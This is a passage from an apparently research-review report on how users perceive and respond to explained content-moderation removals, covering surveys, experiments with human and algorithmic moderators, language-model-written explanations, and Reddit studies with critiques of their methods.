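### The theories people form

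Users who aren't given a reason tend to come up with their own. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 users who had experienced moderation and studied their "folk theories", or informal ideas about how the system works. West found that moderation also affected how users felt about the platform, and argued that moderation should educate people rather than punish them. West drew on the questionnaire from Onlinecensorship.org, so some of these users may also be among the 380 studied by Suzor and colleagues.

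Many of the theories concern political bias. The Australian page owner guessed that the offending post was about either authoritarianism in American politics or a Chinese power grid, and concluded that Facebook was censoring politics. An organic farm shop in the United States suspected Twitter of hiding its tweets about genetically modified ingredients and Hillary Clinton. The owner viewed the account through Tor, a browser that can make a user appear to be in another country, and found tweets that were missing in an ordinary browser. Suzor and colleagues think Twitter more likely withheld the tweets in certain countries, but the owner had no way of knowing this.

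Some Reddit users had uglier theories. One respondent to the survey by Jhaver and colleagues had concluded that the site forbids criticism of Jews but lets people question the moon landing. A notice quoting the offending words might not change that person's mind, but it would at least let others who read the complaint see what the post had said.

Suspicion of this kind extends well beyond people who know they lost a post. CDT found that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them, meaning it had hidden their posts or reduced their reach without telling them. Of these, 39% blamed their political views and 29% their positions on social issues. The sample was just over a thousand people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning*, so the 39% is about 40 people. The survey measured what users believed, and some of them may have had little reach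 because few people wanted to read their posts.

### Who loses posts, and over what

Users who suspect bias in removals may be right. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a platform had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They oversampled transgender people, racial minorities and conservatives. Overall, 29% said they had lost content and 12% said they had lost an account.

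Transgender respondents were more likely than cisgender respondents to have lost content (46% against 26%), and conservatives were more likely than political moderates (34% against 25%). Black respondents weren't significantly more likely than white respondents to have lost content, but 16% of them had lost an account, compared with 10% of white respondents. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for transgender people as for others, and 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates. Because the question covered only removals that people disagreed with, a group that disputes more of its removals will appear to have had more content removed.

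The researchers then asked 207 people from the three groups what content platforms had removed. Conservatives more often described losing misinformation, posts about Covid-19 and offensive material, most of which seemed to break the platforms' rules. Transgender people often described losing posts that a platform had classed as adult content although the posts followed its rules. One had shared a link to an educational blog about genital surgery, and another said that a platform had removed pictures of their cats. Black participants more often described losing posts about racism. The researchers had to rely on people's own descriptions of the removed posts. They note that they are all politically liberal, which may have affected how they judged unclear cases.

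Two of the posts that Facebook removed as hate speech show why naming the rule is often not enough. A conservative had written that he hated LGBT people, and told the researchers that this "was just truth". He knew what he had said and rejected the rule. A Black participant had been discussing anti-racism and thought Facebook objected to a negative mention of white people. Facebook gave both the same reason. A grounded explanation would probably do nothing for the conservative, but the other participant could use it to check the guess and decide whether to argue that the software had misread the post or that the rule itself was wrong.

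### Second opinions on removed posts

None of these researchers could check whether the removals were justified, but a small test on Reddit suggests that users' sense of unfairness is a poor guide. One researcher reviewed 96 removed posts and comments for *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), half of them from accounts opened to stay anonymous, and judged that every one had broken a rule. A wrongful-removal rate of zero is a little hard to believe when only one person judged the posts, but it is very far below the 60% of Reddit users who thought their removal was unfair.

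*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) reports a very different result for Arabic posts on Facebook. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users accused Facebook of deleting posts that supported Palestinians. The researchers asked users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted, and kept 448 for which they had the full text and details. They then paid 106 people from six Arab countries to judge the posts against an Arabic summary of Facebook's rules, with ten people judging each post. The judges didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. To keep out careless or partisan judges, the researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong.

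The judges found no violation in 59% of their 4,480 judgements. When they gave their own opinion instead of applying the rules, they opposed removal 71% of the time. At least seven of the ten judges found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found a violation in 33%. They were more evenly split on the rest.

The ten judges were much harsher on hate speech. All of them wanted to remove a post that called Indians the dirtiest people in the world, and eight wanted to remove one that cursed the Jews. They disagreed with Facebook mostly about posts supporting Palestinians or armed groups. None would have removed a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Magdy and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have treated the prayer as praise for a terrorist, while the judges saw it as ordinary decency towards the dead. The judges had been shown a rule against praising terrorists,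 so a notice that only cited this rule wouldn't have settled the matter. It would also have to say that Facebook counts Yassin as a terrorist and a prayer for him as praise.

These percentages don't measure how often Facebook gets Arabic posts wrong. One of the researchers shared the request for posts with about 10,000 Facebook followers during a protest campaign against the company, and 93% of the people who submitted posts called Facebook "highly biased". The study also had no group of judges from elsewhere, so it can't show whether the disagreement is specific to Arab users. It does show that many of these users had an arguable case. About two-thirds had appealed, but only 16 appeals, roughly one in twenty, got the account restriction lifted.

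### Who is missing

People who gave up on a platform rarely appear in these surveys. Jhaver and colleagues sent their invitations through Reddit within hours of the removal, so a user who had already deleted their account couldn't receive one. Respondents predicted whether they would post again, but some may have cooled down or left for good a week later. The survey also covered only posts that start a discussion. Comments may provoke different reactions, since most people put less work into them.

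Very few respondents were known to have posted hate speech. Jhaver and colleagues didn't report which rules people had broken, and the examples they quote mostly concern things like format and topic. Haimson and colleagues classified removed posts as hate speech for only 13 of their 207 participants, although platforms had applied that label to some others. The Arabic collection probably contains far more, since 28% of its posts were about Jews or Zionists and usually hostile. But Magdy and colleagues asked contributors about penalties, appeals and bias, not whether they understood why Facebook had removed the posts.

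## Experiments on how explained removals are perceived

Reddit users who noticed an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair, but moderators had chosen which removals to explain. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees an explanation, so a clear difference between large groups comes from the message they saw. The results on fairness are less encouraging in the experiments than in the surveys.

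### Three messages about a removed post

Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, tested removal notices on 2,870 internet users, about a third each from the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting any data. Facebook funded the work with an unrestricted gift and, according to the researchers, had no part in it.

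Each participant saw a short offensive post, then a notice that a moderator had removed it, with a blurred copy of the post. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The post was either profane or hateful. The hateful version attacked Mexicans in the United States, Brazilians in Portugal and foreigners in the Netherlands.
- The moderator was either an employee (John, Joost or Pedro) or an algorithm called ModerHate.
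- The message was a bare notice that the post broke the rules, a notice with a working link to the guidelines, or a notice giving a specific reason, either "profanity" or "hate speech".

The experiment had twelve versions, with about 240 people in each. Participants rated the removal on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the two fuller messages changed ratings of a profane post's removal, compared with a bare notice.

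| Rating | Guideline link, algorithm | Guideline link, human | Specific reason, algorithm | Specific reason, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Outcome fairness | −0.28 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Procedural fairness | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Legitimacy (the moderator's right to decide) | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Trust in the moderator | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

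People who got a specific reason from the algorithm rated the process 0.41 points more transparent, on average, than people who got a bare notice from it. Gonçalves and colleagues report an extra 0.33 when the moderator was human, for a total of 0.74. The figures in the other human columns are calculated the same way. Further adjustments apply to hateful posts, lowering the 0.41 to 0.32, for example, but all are too small to distinguish from zero.

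Every estimate has a standard error, which measures how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The estimated gain in transparency is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.11, so the likely range is 0.19 to 0.63, and the gain is almost certainly real. For outcome fairness, the estimate is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.12, so the likely range is −0.29 to 0.19. A specific reason from the algorithm may have had no effect on outcome fairness, and it is unlikely to have raised it by more than a fifth of a point.

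The estimates in the human column are slightly more encouraging. Gonçalves and colleagues didn't test them separately, but the margins of error should be about as wide as those for the algorithm, so the 0.22 for procedural fairness would be borderline statistically significant. For a hateful post, the same estimate falls to 0.11. If a specific reason from a human moderator makes the process seem fairer, the effect is small.

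Even the gain in transparency may be mostly an impression. One statement participants rated was that users like them get "detailed information to understand the removal". A bare notice contains no such information, yet its average transparency rating was 4.90 for the algorithm and 4.66 for the human, both above the midpoint of 4. With a specific reason, the ratings were 5.26 and 5.33. The researchers had predicted that people would find an algorithm less transparent than a person, but with a bare notice they found the opposite.

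People thought the outcome less fair (−0.28) and trusted the moderator less (−0.26) when an algorithm sent them a link to the guidelines than when it sent a bare notice. When a human moderator sent the link, perceived fairness didn't change. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect algorithms to personalise their messages and are disappointed by a general link. They hadn't predicted this result, and thirty of their estimates involve the message, so one or two would look significant by chance. The loss of trust also shrinks to −0.08 for hateful posts, though that adjustment is uncertain. A guideline link therefore seems not to improve perceived fairness, and may reduce it when software makes the decision.

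The message mattered much less than the post. Participants rated removing the hateful post 0.92 points fairer than removing the profane one. Each extra point of agreement with the post, also on a seven-point scale, lowered ratings of outcome fairness by 0.13 points, so someone who agreed with it completely would rate the removal 0.78 points less fair than someone who disagreed completely.

### Bystanders, obvious violations and a one-word reason

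None of the participants had written the post. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that people whose own posts are removed may react more strongly than bystanders, or even in the opposite direction, because people are often more willing to restrict what others publish than what they publish themselves. Testing this would have been hard, since the researchers would have had to get people to write hate speech.

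Bystanders' opinions still matter to a platform, and a complaint from the user whose post was removed can change them. Weber, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Say What?*, showed 1,586 people in the same three countries the removal of a hateful post, followed by the user's public complaint. When the user appealed to freedom of speech, participants thought the moderation was less fair. If the platform says nothing in public, bystanders hear only the user's account of the removal. A public explanation might counter that account, but the experiment was about complaints and doesn't show whether it would.

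The removals were also obviously correct, and most people don't need to be told why a platform removed a post attacking Mexicans. Participants rated outcome fairness 5.45 out of 7 on average, and the gap between the two kinds of post suggests an average of about 6 for hate speech, which left little room for explanations to raise the rating.

Moderation software often confuses hate speech with profanity, the two kinds of post that Gonçalves and colleagues used. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, among the 0.5% of tweets that software scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were merely offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group. A platform that acted on those scores would often remove a profane post and tell its author that it was hate speech. No participant in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues saw a reason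 that didn't fit the post, so their results can't show whether people would notice the mismatch.

When people disagree about a post, they seem to judge the moderator mostly by whether they agree with the decision. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, picked nine Facebook posts whose removal divided opinion in a preliminary survey. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, with the result chosen at random, and attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about the legitimacy of the process, for a total score between 5 and 25. Decisions attributed to experts scored 1.14 points above the average for the four processes. The score rose by 1.87 points with each step up the scale of participants' agreement with the decision.

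The third limit on Gonçalves and colleagues' findings is that they never tested a grounded explanation. Their "specific reason" was only a category label, with no reference to words in the post, no quoted definition and no mention of whom the post demeaned. A notice that only names a category gives a person who disagrees with the decision nothing to reconsider.

The closest thing to a test of grounded explanations comes from online games. *Explainable moderation in multiplayer games* showed players six explanations of an automated temporary ban for toxic behaviour. Techniques from explainable AI research were only slightly better than the best explanation game companies already use. But players thought the ban was fairer, and reacted better emotionally, when the explanation included evidence of what the offender had done. Toxic behaviour is a broader category than hate speech, and a temporary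 ban is a different penalty from removing a post. But the result is still a reason to expect quoting the offending words to work better than naming a rule.

Henning and Langenbach also report, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, that giving reasons makes government decisions seem fairer. But a citizen who applies to a public office usually wants to know the reason for its decision, whereas a bystander reading an insult can already guess why it would be removed.

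### Transparency and trust in automated moderation

Brunk, Mattern and Riehle (2019), in *Effect of Transparency and Trust on Acceptance of Automatic Online Comment Moderation*, tested whether explaining how moderation software works leads users to trust it and accept its decisions, as platforms hope. Their online experiment used a comment moderation system that explained itself to varying degrees. They concluded that users won't trust a system without transparency, but the system's actual level of transparency made no difference to whether people accepted it.

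Those two findings are compatible if trust depends on how transparent a system seems. Gonçalves and colleagues also found that a notice could seem more transparent without making the removal seem fairer.

In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) showed 676 participants a system that classified posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They varied whether AI, humans or both classified the posts, and whether the system flagged them. They also varied transparency. Some participants could not see how the system classified posts, some could, and some could also give the algorithm feedback.

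Giving feedback raised trust because it made people feel they had some control. In general, participants trusted AI as much as they trusted humans, but this depended on which assumptions about machines the AI label brought to mind.

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In an article from Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, Molina similarly says that people need to understand an AI system as well as trust it, and to be sceptical about its weaknesses. A feedback button that does nothing might make users feel as much in control as one that works.

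How clear a violation is may also affect whether people trust software as much as a human moderator. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, tested how 478 people reacted to removals of hate speech against groups defined by characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation. Participants trusted and accepted the decisions about equally whether AI, a human or both together had made them.

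Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) built an imitation social network for *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* and had participants use it for two days. The participants came across moderated comments, some plainly abusive and others ambiguous. The experiment had 397 American participants, who created their own posts and logged in at least twice a day, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a summary by Unitary, a company that sells moderation software. People trusted the decision less when an automated system had made it than when other users had, especially if the comment was ambiguous. Their ratings of fairness didn't differ.

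This is probably the most realistic of the experiments, since participants had a reason to read the feed besides answering questions about it. Its result suggests that experiments with obvious hate speech overstate how relaxed people are about automated removals. The football comment is ambiguous, and "our software removed this" would be a poor way to start explaining its removal.

### Warnings and bans

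People may object to the penalty that usually comes with an explanation. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked 200 Americans who use Reddit or Twitter to rate moderators' decisions from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). Half saw four illegal posts, and the other half saw four that were legal but abusive. In each case the platform removed the post and either warned the author or banned them permanently.

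For the legal posts, which Cai and colleagues describe as sexist or racist, participants rated warnings as fairer than bans. Warnings had an average fairness rating of 4.26 on Reddit and 4.21 on Twitter, compared with 3.65 and 3.83 for bans. Cai and colleagues conclude that a gentler approach is fairer for this kind of abuse and that bans suit illegal posts.

But they used a different post for each decision. One of the warned users had praised a man for shooting people in a gay nightclub, and the other had said that feminists should be stopped and that he wouldn't mind if they were raped. One of the banned users had called for tear gas against Mexican children at the border, and the other had mocked "leftie sheep" for wearing masks during the Covid-19 pandemic and threatened to cough on them. Participants may have disliked the bans because the banned users' posts were milder. They rated punishment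 as similarly necessary for all four posts, which doesn't suggest that they wanted leniency for the warned users in particular.

The notice about the mask post quoted Reddit's rule against attacking "marginalized or vulnerable groups", and people who wear masks are not obviously such a group. Some participants may have rated that ban low on fairness because the explanation worked as intended and let them see that the rule didn't fit the post.

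Cai and colleagues also write that explanations improve fairness in some situations and not in others. Their experiment can't support this claim because every notice quoted a rule, so no participant saw a decision without a reason.

### What people who report posts want to know

A user who reports a hateful post also needs to know how the platform will handle the case. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, had 2,936 Americans read seven posts that broke typical platform rules and report one of them. About a fifth chose a post that called Mexicans filthy criminals. Each person used one of 54 versions of the reporting form, which varied in how finely they divided violations into categories, how much of the guidelines they showed, whether they had a text box for comments, and whether they included a notice that a human or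 a bot would review the report.

Participants rated the form on three seven-point scales. Showing the guidelines raised the transparency rating from 5.15 to 5.33, and adding examples of posts that break them raised it to 5.44, though this further gain could be due to chance. Adding a text box raised the rating for being able to fully express objections from 4.94 to 5.67, the largest effect in the experiment. Participants found the form with the text box slightly more demanding (3.86 against 3.66) but were no less willing to use it again.

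These guidelines helped a little, whereas the link used by Gonçalves and colleagues didn't. Timing may explain the difference, since a person filling in a report can use the rules to decide what to write, while a person reading a removal notice can only check a decision already made. Shim and Jhaver also put the rules on the page instead of behind a link.

No version of the form changed whether people believed that the platform would treat all reports consistently, and it didn't matter whether a human or a bot would review them. Participants could hardly judge consistency from a form, because they would need to see what happened to their report and to other people's.

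Many of them asked for this. Requests for a timely review and a message about the result were the largest theme among the suggestions Shim and Jhaver sorted, at 29%. Fourteen people wanted to highlight the part of the post that broke the rules. A platform that let them do so would have the start of a grounded explanation before a moderator opened the case, although it might repeat the mistake of a reporter who highlighted *adelfí* in the football comment.

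### Explanations written by language models

Language models could now write a separate explanation for each removal, and several recent studies have tested how people respond to such explanations. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), three language models explained why posts on Twitter had been censored in particular countries, and people judged the explanations. Like the volunteers who rated *Explain the Flag*, these judges were assessing explanations of strangers' posts.

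*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) reports a preregistered experiment outside moderation. The 128 participants looked at charts showing what influenced an AI system's decisions in seven situations, with and without an explanation written by a language model. On five-point scales, the explanations raised self-reported understanding of the charts by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26. Both ratings rose in all seven situations, and people who knew least about such charts gained most.

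This fairly consistent effect is encouraging for platforms whose users will mostly know nothing about classifiers. But the participants rated their own understanding, and people can be confident that they understand an explanation that is wrong. The gain in trust came partly through this sense of understanding. GPT-3's arguments that harmless tweets were hateful had already swayed readers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) sets out a better way to test for this danger. The researchers gave people a question and a language model's answer, either alone or with an explanation, such as a justification that another model wrote afterwards. They chose participants who knew enough to follow the explanation but couldn't check the answer. They also wanted questions that the model often got wrong, because if a model is nearly always right, people who believe everything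 it writes will be right too, and the researchers can't distinguish them from careful readers.

An experiment with only correct removals has the same limitation. A good explanation should make justified removals seem fairer and mistaken ones seem less fair. To test this, an experiment would need to include mistaken removals, like that of the football comment, and compare a grounded explanation with a bare notice for both kinds.

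### Why the surveys and the experiments disagree

On Reddit, people who noticed an explanation rated the removal about one point fairer on a five-point scale, or a quarter of the scale's length. In the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, the likely effect of a specific reason from the algorithm was at most 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, or about 3% of its length. Several differences in the studies' designs could explain this gap.

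The Reddit survey mostly compared an explanation with no message, while the experiment compared it with a bare removal notice, so part of the apparent benefit on Reddit may come from being notified. The Reddit result may also have been inflated because moderators chose which removals to explain and some users remembered the reasons better than others. Random assignment in the experiment avoids both problems.

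But the Reddit users had also lost something they had written. They knew what they had meant, and many thought they had followed the rules, so an explanation could answer a question they had. Participants in the experiments were mostly looking at abuse by strangers. The two sets of results may not conflict, since an explanation might help an author considerably and do nothing for a bystander.

How much weight each design deserves depends on the claim:

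- *Naming the rule makes an obvious removal seem fairer to onlookers.* The experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues is much the better evidence, and it suggests that any effect is very small.
- *Naming the rule makes moderation seem more transparent.* Here too the experiment is the better guide, and the answer is yes, by about half a point out of seven. It doesn't follow that people understand the decision better.
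- *Many authors don't know why they lost a post.* Only the surveys can show this. Nobody can learn it by showing invented removals to a panel of strangers.
- *Explanations make authors feel fairly treated.* The surveys asked the right people but made an unreliable comparison, and the experiments did the reverse. A benefit is likely, given the result from online games, but the one-point gap on Reddit is probably an overestimate.
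- *Grounded explanations work better than specific reasons.* Neither the Reddit survey nor the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues bears on this. The games experiment does, for bans and toxic behaviour.

All of these claims are about opinions. *Who, Why, and How* criticises earlier research for focusing on them and neglecting how people behave after a removal. Users can stop or continue posting slurs whether or not they think a decision was fair.

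## What users do after an explained removal: Reddit records

Reddit keeps a public record of much of its moderation, so researchers can study what people do after a removal as well as what they say about it. Moderators who take down a post often explain why in a comment under it. The post disappears from the subreddit's main page, but people already in the discussion can still open it and read the comment. The author's later posts are also public. Moderators did not assign these explanations at random, so each result below depends heavily on who was in the comparison group.

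### Authors who got an explanation

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the explanations by topic and found that many taught users the norms of the subreddit. They then used regression to link explanations to whether users posted again and whether they had another post removed.

Reddit users who got an explanation for a removal had lower odds of another removal than users who didn't. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that explanations from human moderators were not significantly better than those from bots at preventing later removals.

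*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) reports that people in the 2019 study who got explanations also posted less afterwards. By contrast, *Who, Why, and How* cites that study as evidence that explanations can encourage people to stay engaged. The *Bystanders* account is safer to rely on because Jhaver also worked on the 2019 study.

Less posting makes the drop in removals hard to interpret. Suppose each of a user's posts has a one in five chance of being removed. If he posts five more times, the chance of at least one more removal is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the explanation annoys him and he posts only three more times, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The odds of another removal, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, fall from about 2 to about 1 even though he has learned nothing from the explanation.

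*Balancing Acts*, a more recent study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, tests whether moderation provokes a backlash, so that people post more and worse, or teaches them the rules. The study followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits, with more than 99,000 posts, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and get more upvotes, Reddit's measure of approval. Both changes were stronger when users also got an explanation or guidelines.

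Getting more upvotes is some evidence of learning, since a person who only posts less has no obvious reason to write more popular posts. But upvotes measure what a particular community likes, so in a subreddit whose members enjoy jokes about immigrants, a nastier joke might get more upvotes.

### The bad day problem

People often break a rule on a bad day. A user who insults someone during an argument on Monday will probably behave better on Thursday even if no moderator notices, because the argument is over. A researcher who compares behaviour before and after a removal will attribute this improvement to the removal. Comparing explained with unexplained removals helps only if both groups of users were equally likely to calm down.

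Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) got around part of this problem in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* by studying ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Moderators there don't delete comments instantly, so some users keep commenting after they break a rule but before they are told. Any change in their behavior that begins only after the deletion therefore probably comes from the deletion.

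Using this method, Srinivasan and colleagues found that deleting a comment reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but they found no evidence that it improved users' behaviour in other ways. The method works only for people active enough to comment during the gap, and the study examined deletion itself. Nobody seems to have used the method to study explanations, although it would suit them because moderators sometimes remove a post first and explain later. Users' behaviour between the removal and the explanation would show how much the explanation adds.

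### Bystanders who saw somebody else's explanation

A removed post may have hundreds of readers besides its author. General deterrence is criminologists' term for the effect of a punishment on people who only see or hear about it. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha looked for this effect in r/AskReddit, where 43 million members ask and answer questions, and r/science, where 31 million members discuss research. They collected 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users from December 2021 to December 2022, although their summary table lists only about 5.8 million posts. They had also planned to include r/politics and r/technology but found no explanations there.

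The researchers focused on explanations that moderators posted in June 2022. There were 257 in r/AskReddit, all from bots, and 379 in r/science, all from people. Reddit doesn't publish who reads what, so the researchers counted anyone who had commented in one of those discussions as a bystander. The comparison group was people who had posted in the same subreddit during the previous months but had never commented in a discussion with an explanation.

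Because the two groups might differ in many ways, the researchers used each person's earlier behaviour to estimate how likely they were to be a bystander. They looked at how often the person posted and commented, how many of their posts moderators had removed, the votes they got and the words they used. They then sorted people with similar likelihoods into bands and compared how much bystanders and others changed within each band. This left 4,842 bystanders and 146,922 others in r/AskReddit, and 4,890 and 176,324 in r/science.

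| Change among bystanders, relative to the comparison group | r/AskReddit | r/science |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments per day | +0.453 | +0.025 |
| Comments as a share of everything they posted | +19 percentage points | +22 percentage points |
| Share of their new threads that moderators removed | 0.0 (no clear change) | +0.1 percentage points (no clear change) |

Jhaver, Rathi and Saha conclude that public explanations make a community more active. They suggest that people post more when they can see that moderators look after the community.

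The design could produce this result even if explanations had no effect. For example, two people might each have commented 30 times between December and May. On 15 June, one of them comments under a post that a moderator has removed, so the researchers count that person as a bystander from that date. The other lost interest in May. The researchers give this person a random starting date in June and find few comments after it. Every bystander was active on the starting date, because the researchers identified bystanders by their comments, while some of the comparison group had already left. Matching people on earlier behaviour doesn't remove this difference.

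The comparison also does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the removal. Bystanders saw a removed post and a reason, while the others may have seen neither. To find out what the reason adds, the researchers would also have needed bystanders who saw unexplained removals.

The lack of an effect on removals is more believable, since it isn't obvious how bored people in the comparison group would mask one. It contradicts the hope that bystanders learn the rules from other people's mistakes, and Shan and Qiu's finding that users learned partly from seeing others lose posts. But the measure covers only new threads, which were about 5% of the posts listed for r/AskReddit and just over 1% of those for r/science, so it would miss a bystander who became more polite in comments. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha point out that someone might learn the one rule in the explanation and go on breaking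 the others.

### How Zhou and colleagues score behaviour

*Who, Why, and How*, by Siyi Zhou and colleagues, is by far the largest of these studies. It covers 11,795,036 moderation events from January 2021 to December 2025, involving nearly 9.3 million users and more than 61,000 subreddits. Each event is a message in which a moderator tells a named user about a removal. The study can therefore compare kinds of explanation, but it can't show whether explaining works better than silence, because it includes no users whose posts were removed without a message.

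Zhou and colleagues give each user three scores between 0 and 1. Self-censorship means posting much less than before. They count the user's posts in a fixed period before the removal and an equal period after it, and calculate:

log ratio = ln(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1))

self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (log ratio + 1.846)))

The 1 in the first formula stands for the removed post. A log ratio of 0 means someone posts as much as before. The score reaches 0.5 at a log ratio of −1.846, when they post about 16% as much. Only one Reddit user in twenty drops that far in an ordinary month.

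Resistance means carrying on breaking the rules:

removal rate = later removals ÷ (later posts + later removals)

resistance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20 × (removal rate − 0.5)))

The second formula has 20 where the printed version has 0.2, because Zhou and colleagues say they used 20 and only 20 fits the tiny scores they report. The curve is so steep that a removal rate of 0.25 gives a score of 0.007, and a rate of 0.75 gives 0.993.

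Compliance is whatever remains:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

The table applies these formulas to an invented user who had posted nine times before writing the post that moderators removed.

| What the user does next | Self-censorship | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts ten times, with no removals | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Posts five times, with no removals | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
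| Posts once, with no removals | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Posts ten times, with a removal rate of 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Posts ten slurs, respelled so that no moderator notices | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The last user gets the same scores as the first. Here and below, "compliance" means that someone is still posting and moderators are removing little of what they post.

The self-censorship score is also undefined for the users it matters most for, those who never post again, because their number of later posts is 0 and 0 has no logarithm. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they handled these users. Someone who had posted nothing before the removed post can hardly score as self-censoring, because even a single later post gives a log ratio of 0.

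### Bots, teams and named moderators

Zhou and colleagues sorted the moderators by username. They counted accounts with "bot" or "auto" in the name as bots, those with "modteam" as shared team accounts, and all others as personal accounts.

Users messaged by a bot complied the most. On average, they scored 0.078 higher on compliance than users messaged by a team account and 0.045 higher than users messaged by a personal account. They also scored lower on self-censorship, by 0.085 and 0.072 respectively. The differences in resistance were statistically significant but negligible, because most users in every group had no further removals.

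Zhou and colleagues think people take a bot's message less personally. They suggest that a team account combines the drawbacks of a bot and a human moderator, since it isn't clearly either one and the user can't see whom to argue with. This is plausible, but the researchers had no way to ask the users. Bots and human moderators also handle very different cases, as the counts in the appendix to *Who, Why, and How* show.

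| Who sent the message | Messages | About account problems | About harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 10.2 million | 55% | 0.5% |
| Team account | 0.6 million | 18% | 7.0% |
| Personal account | 1.1 million | 15% | 3.8% |

"Account problems" include having an account that is too new or has too little karma, the points Reddit users earn from upvotes. More than half of the bots' messages therefore tell people they can't post yet, which they can easily fix by waiting. Many of these users must have posted little or nothing before, so the formula gives them a low self-censorship score almost automatically.

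The difference between bots and humans appeared within every category of violation, so the mix of categories can't fully explain it. It was modest for formatting mistakes and much larger for harmful content. But cases within a category also differ. A bot typically removes a post because it contains a listed word, while a moderator who steps in personally may be dealing with someone who has caused trouble for weeks. Moderators may also ban such a person from the subreddit, and in the data a banned user's silence looks the same as self-censorship.

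Despite these doubts, the result matters to anyone who wants software to send explanations. People in some experiments trusted automated decisions less, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that Reddit users behave worse after hearing from a bot.

### How much of this concerns hate speech

The "harmful or illegal content" category has 131,113 messages, only 1.1% of all the events. Bots sent 51,503 of them, team accounts 38,982 and personal accounts 40,628.

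Hate speech would be only part of this 1.1%. Zhou and colleagues sorted the messages by keyword, then grouped the keywords into categories. The harmful category combines "harmful or malicious content" with copyright infringement, sexting and sexual content involving minors. In a smaller count by keyword, copyright accounts for 130 of the category's 367 entries. Hate speech is not listed separately. Some of it may have been counted under "prohibited content", which is in the rule violations category.

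People who posted harmful or illegal content had the highest average self-censorship, or giving up (0.145), the highest resistance, or carrying on (0.097), and the lowest compliance (0.765). For formatting mistakes, such as a missing tag, average self-censorship was 0.081 and compliance was 0.878. On these measures, removal notices had better results for formatting mistakes than for harmful or illegal content.

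### Reasons, length and exclamation marks

Zhou and colleagues come closest to addressing what a good explanation looks like when they analyze the messages' wording. They ran the messages through LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as causes or negative tone. They then combined categories that tend to occur together into 32 scales and used regression to relate each scale to the three scores.

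Messages that scored high on causal reasoning, meaning they used many words about causes and insight, were associated with less resistance (slope = −0.23). This is encouraging for explanations that give an actual reason. But in cases about account problems, they were also associated with slightly more self-censorship.

Messages with more words and longer sentences were associated with more resistance. The slope seemed much steeper for some violations than for others. The table lists the slopes for resistance on five of the scales.

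| Style of message | Account problems | Harmful or illegal content | Does the difference pass the researchers' own test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and elaborate | 0.19 | 0.90 | No |
| Numbers and references to the community | 0.34 | 1.14 | Yes |
| Causal reasoning | −0.29 | −0.60 | No |
| Exclamation marks and words about helping | −0.32 | −1.05 | Yes |
| Emphatic, negative and about the past | 0.00 | −0.73 | Yes |

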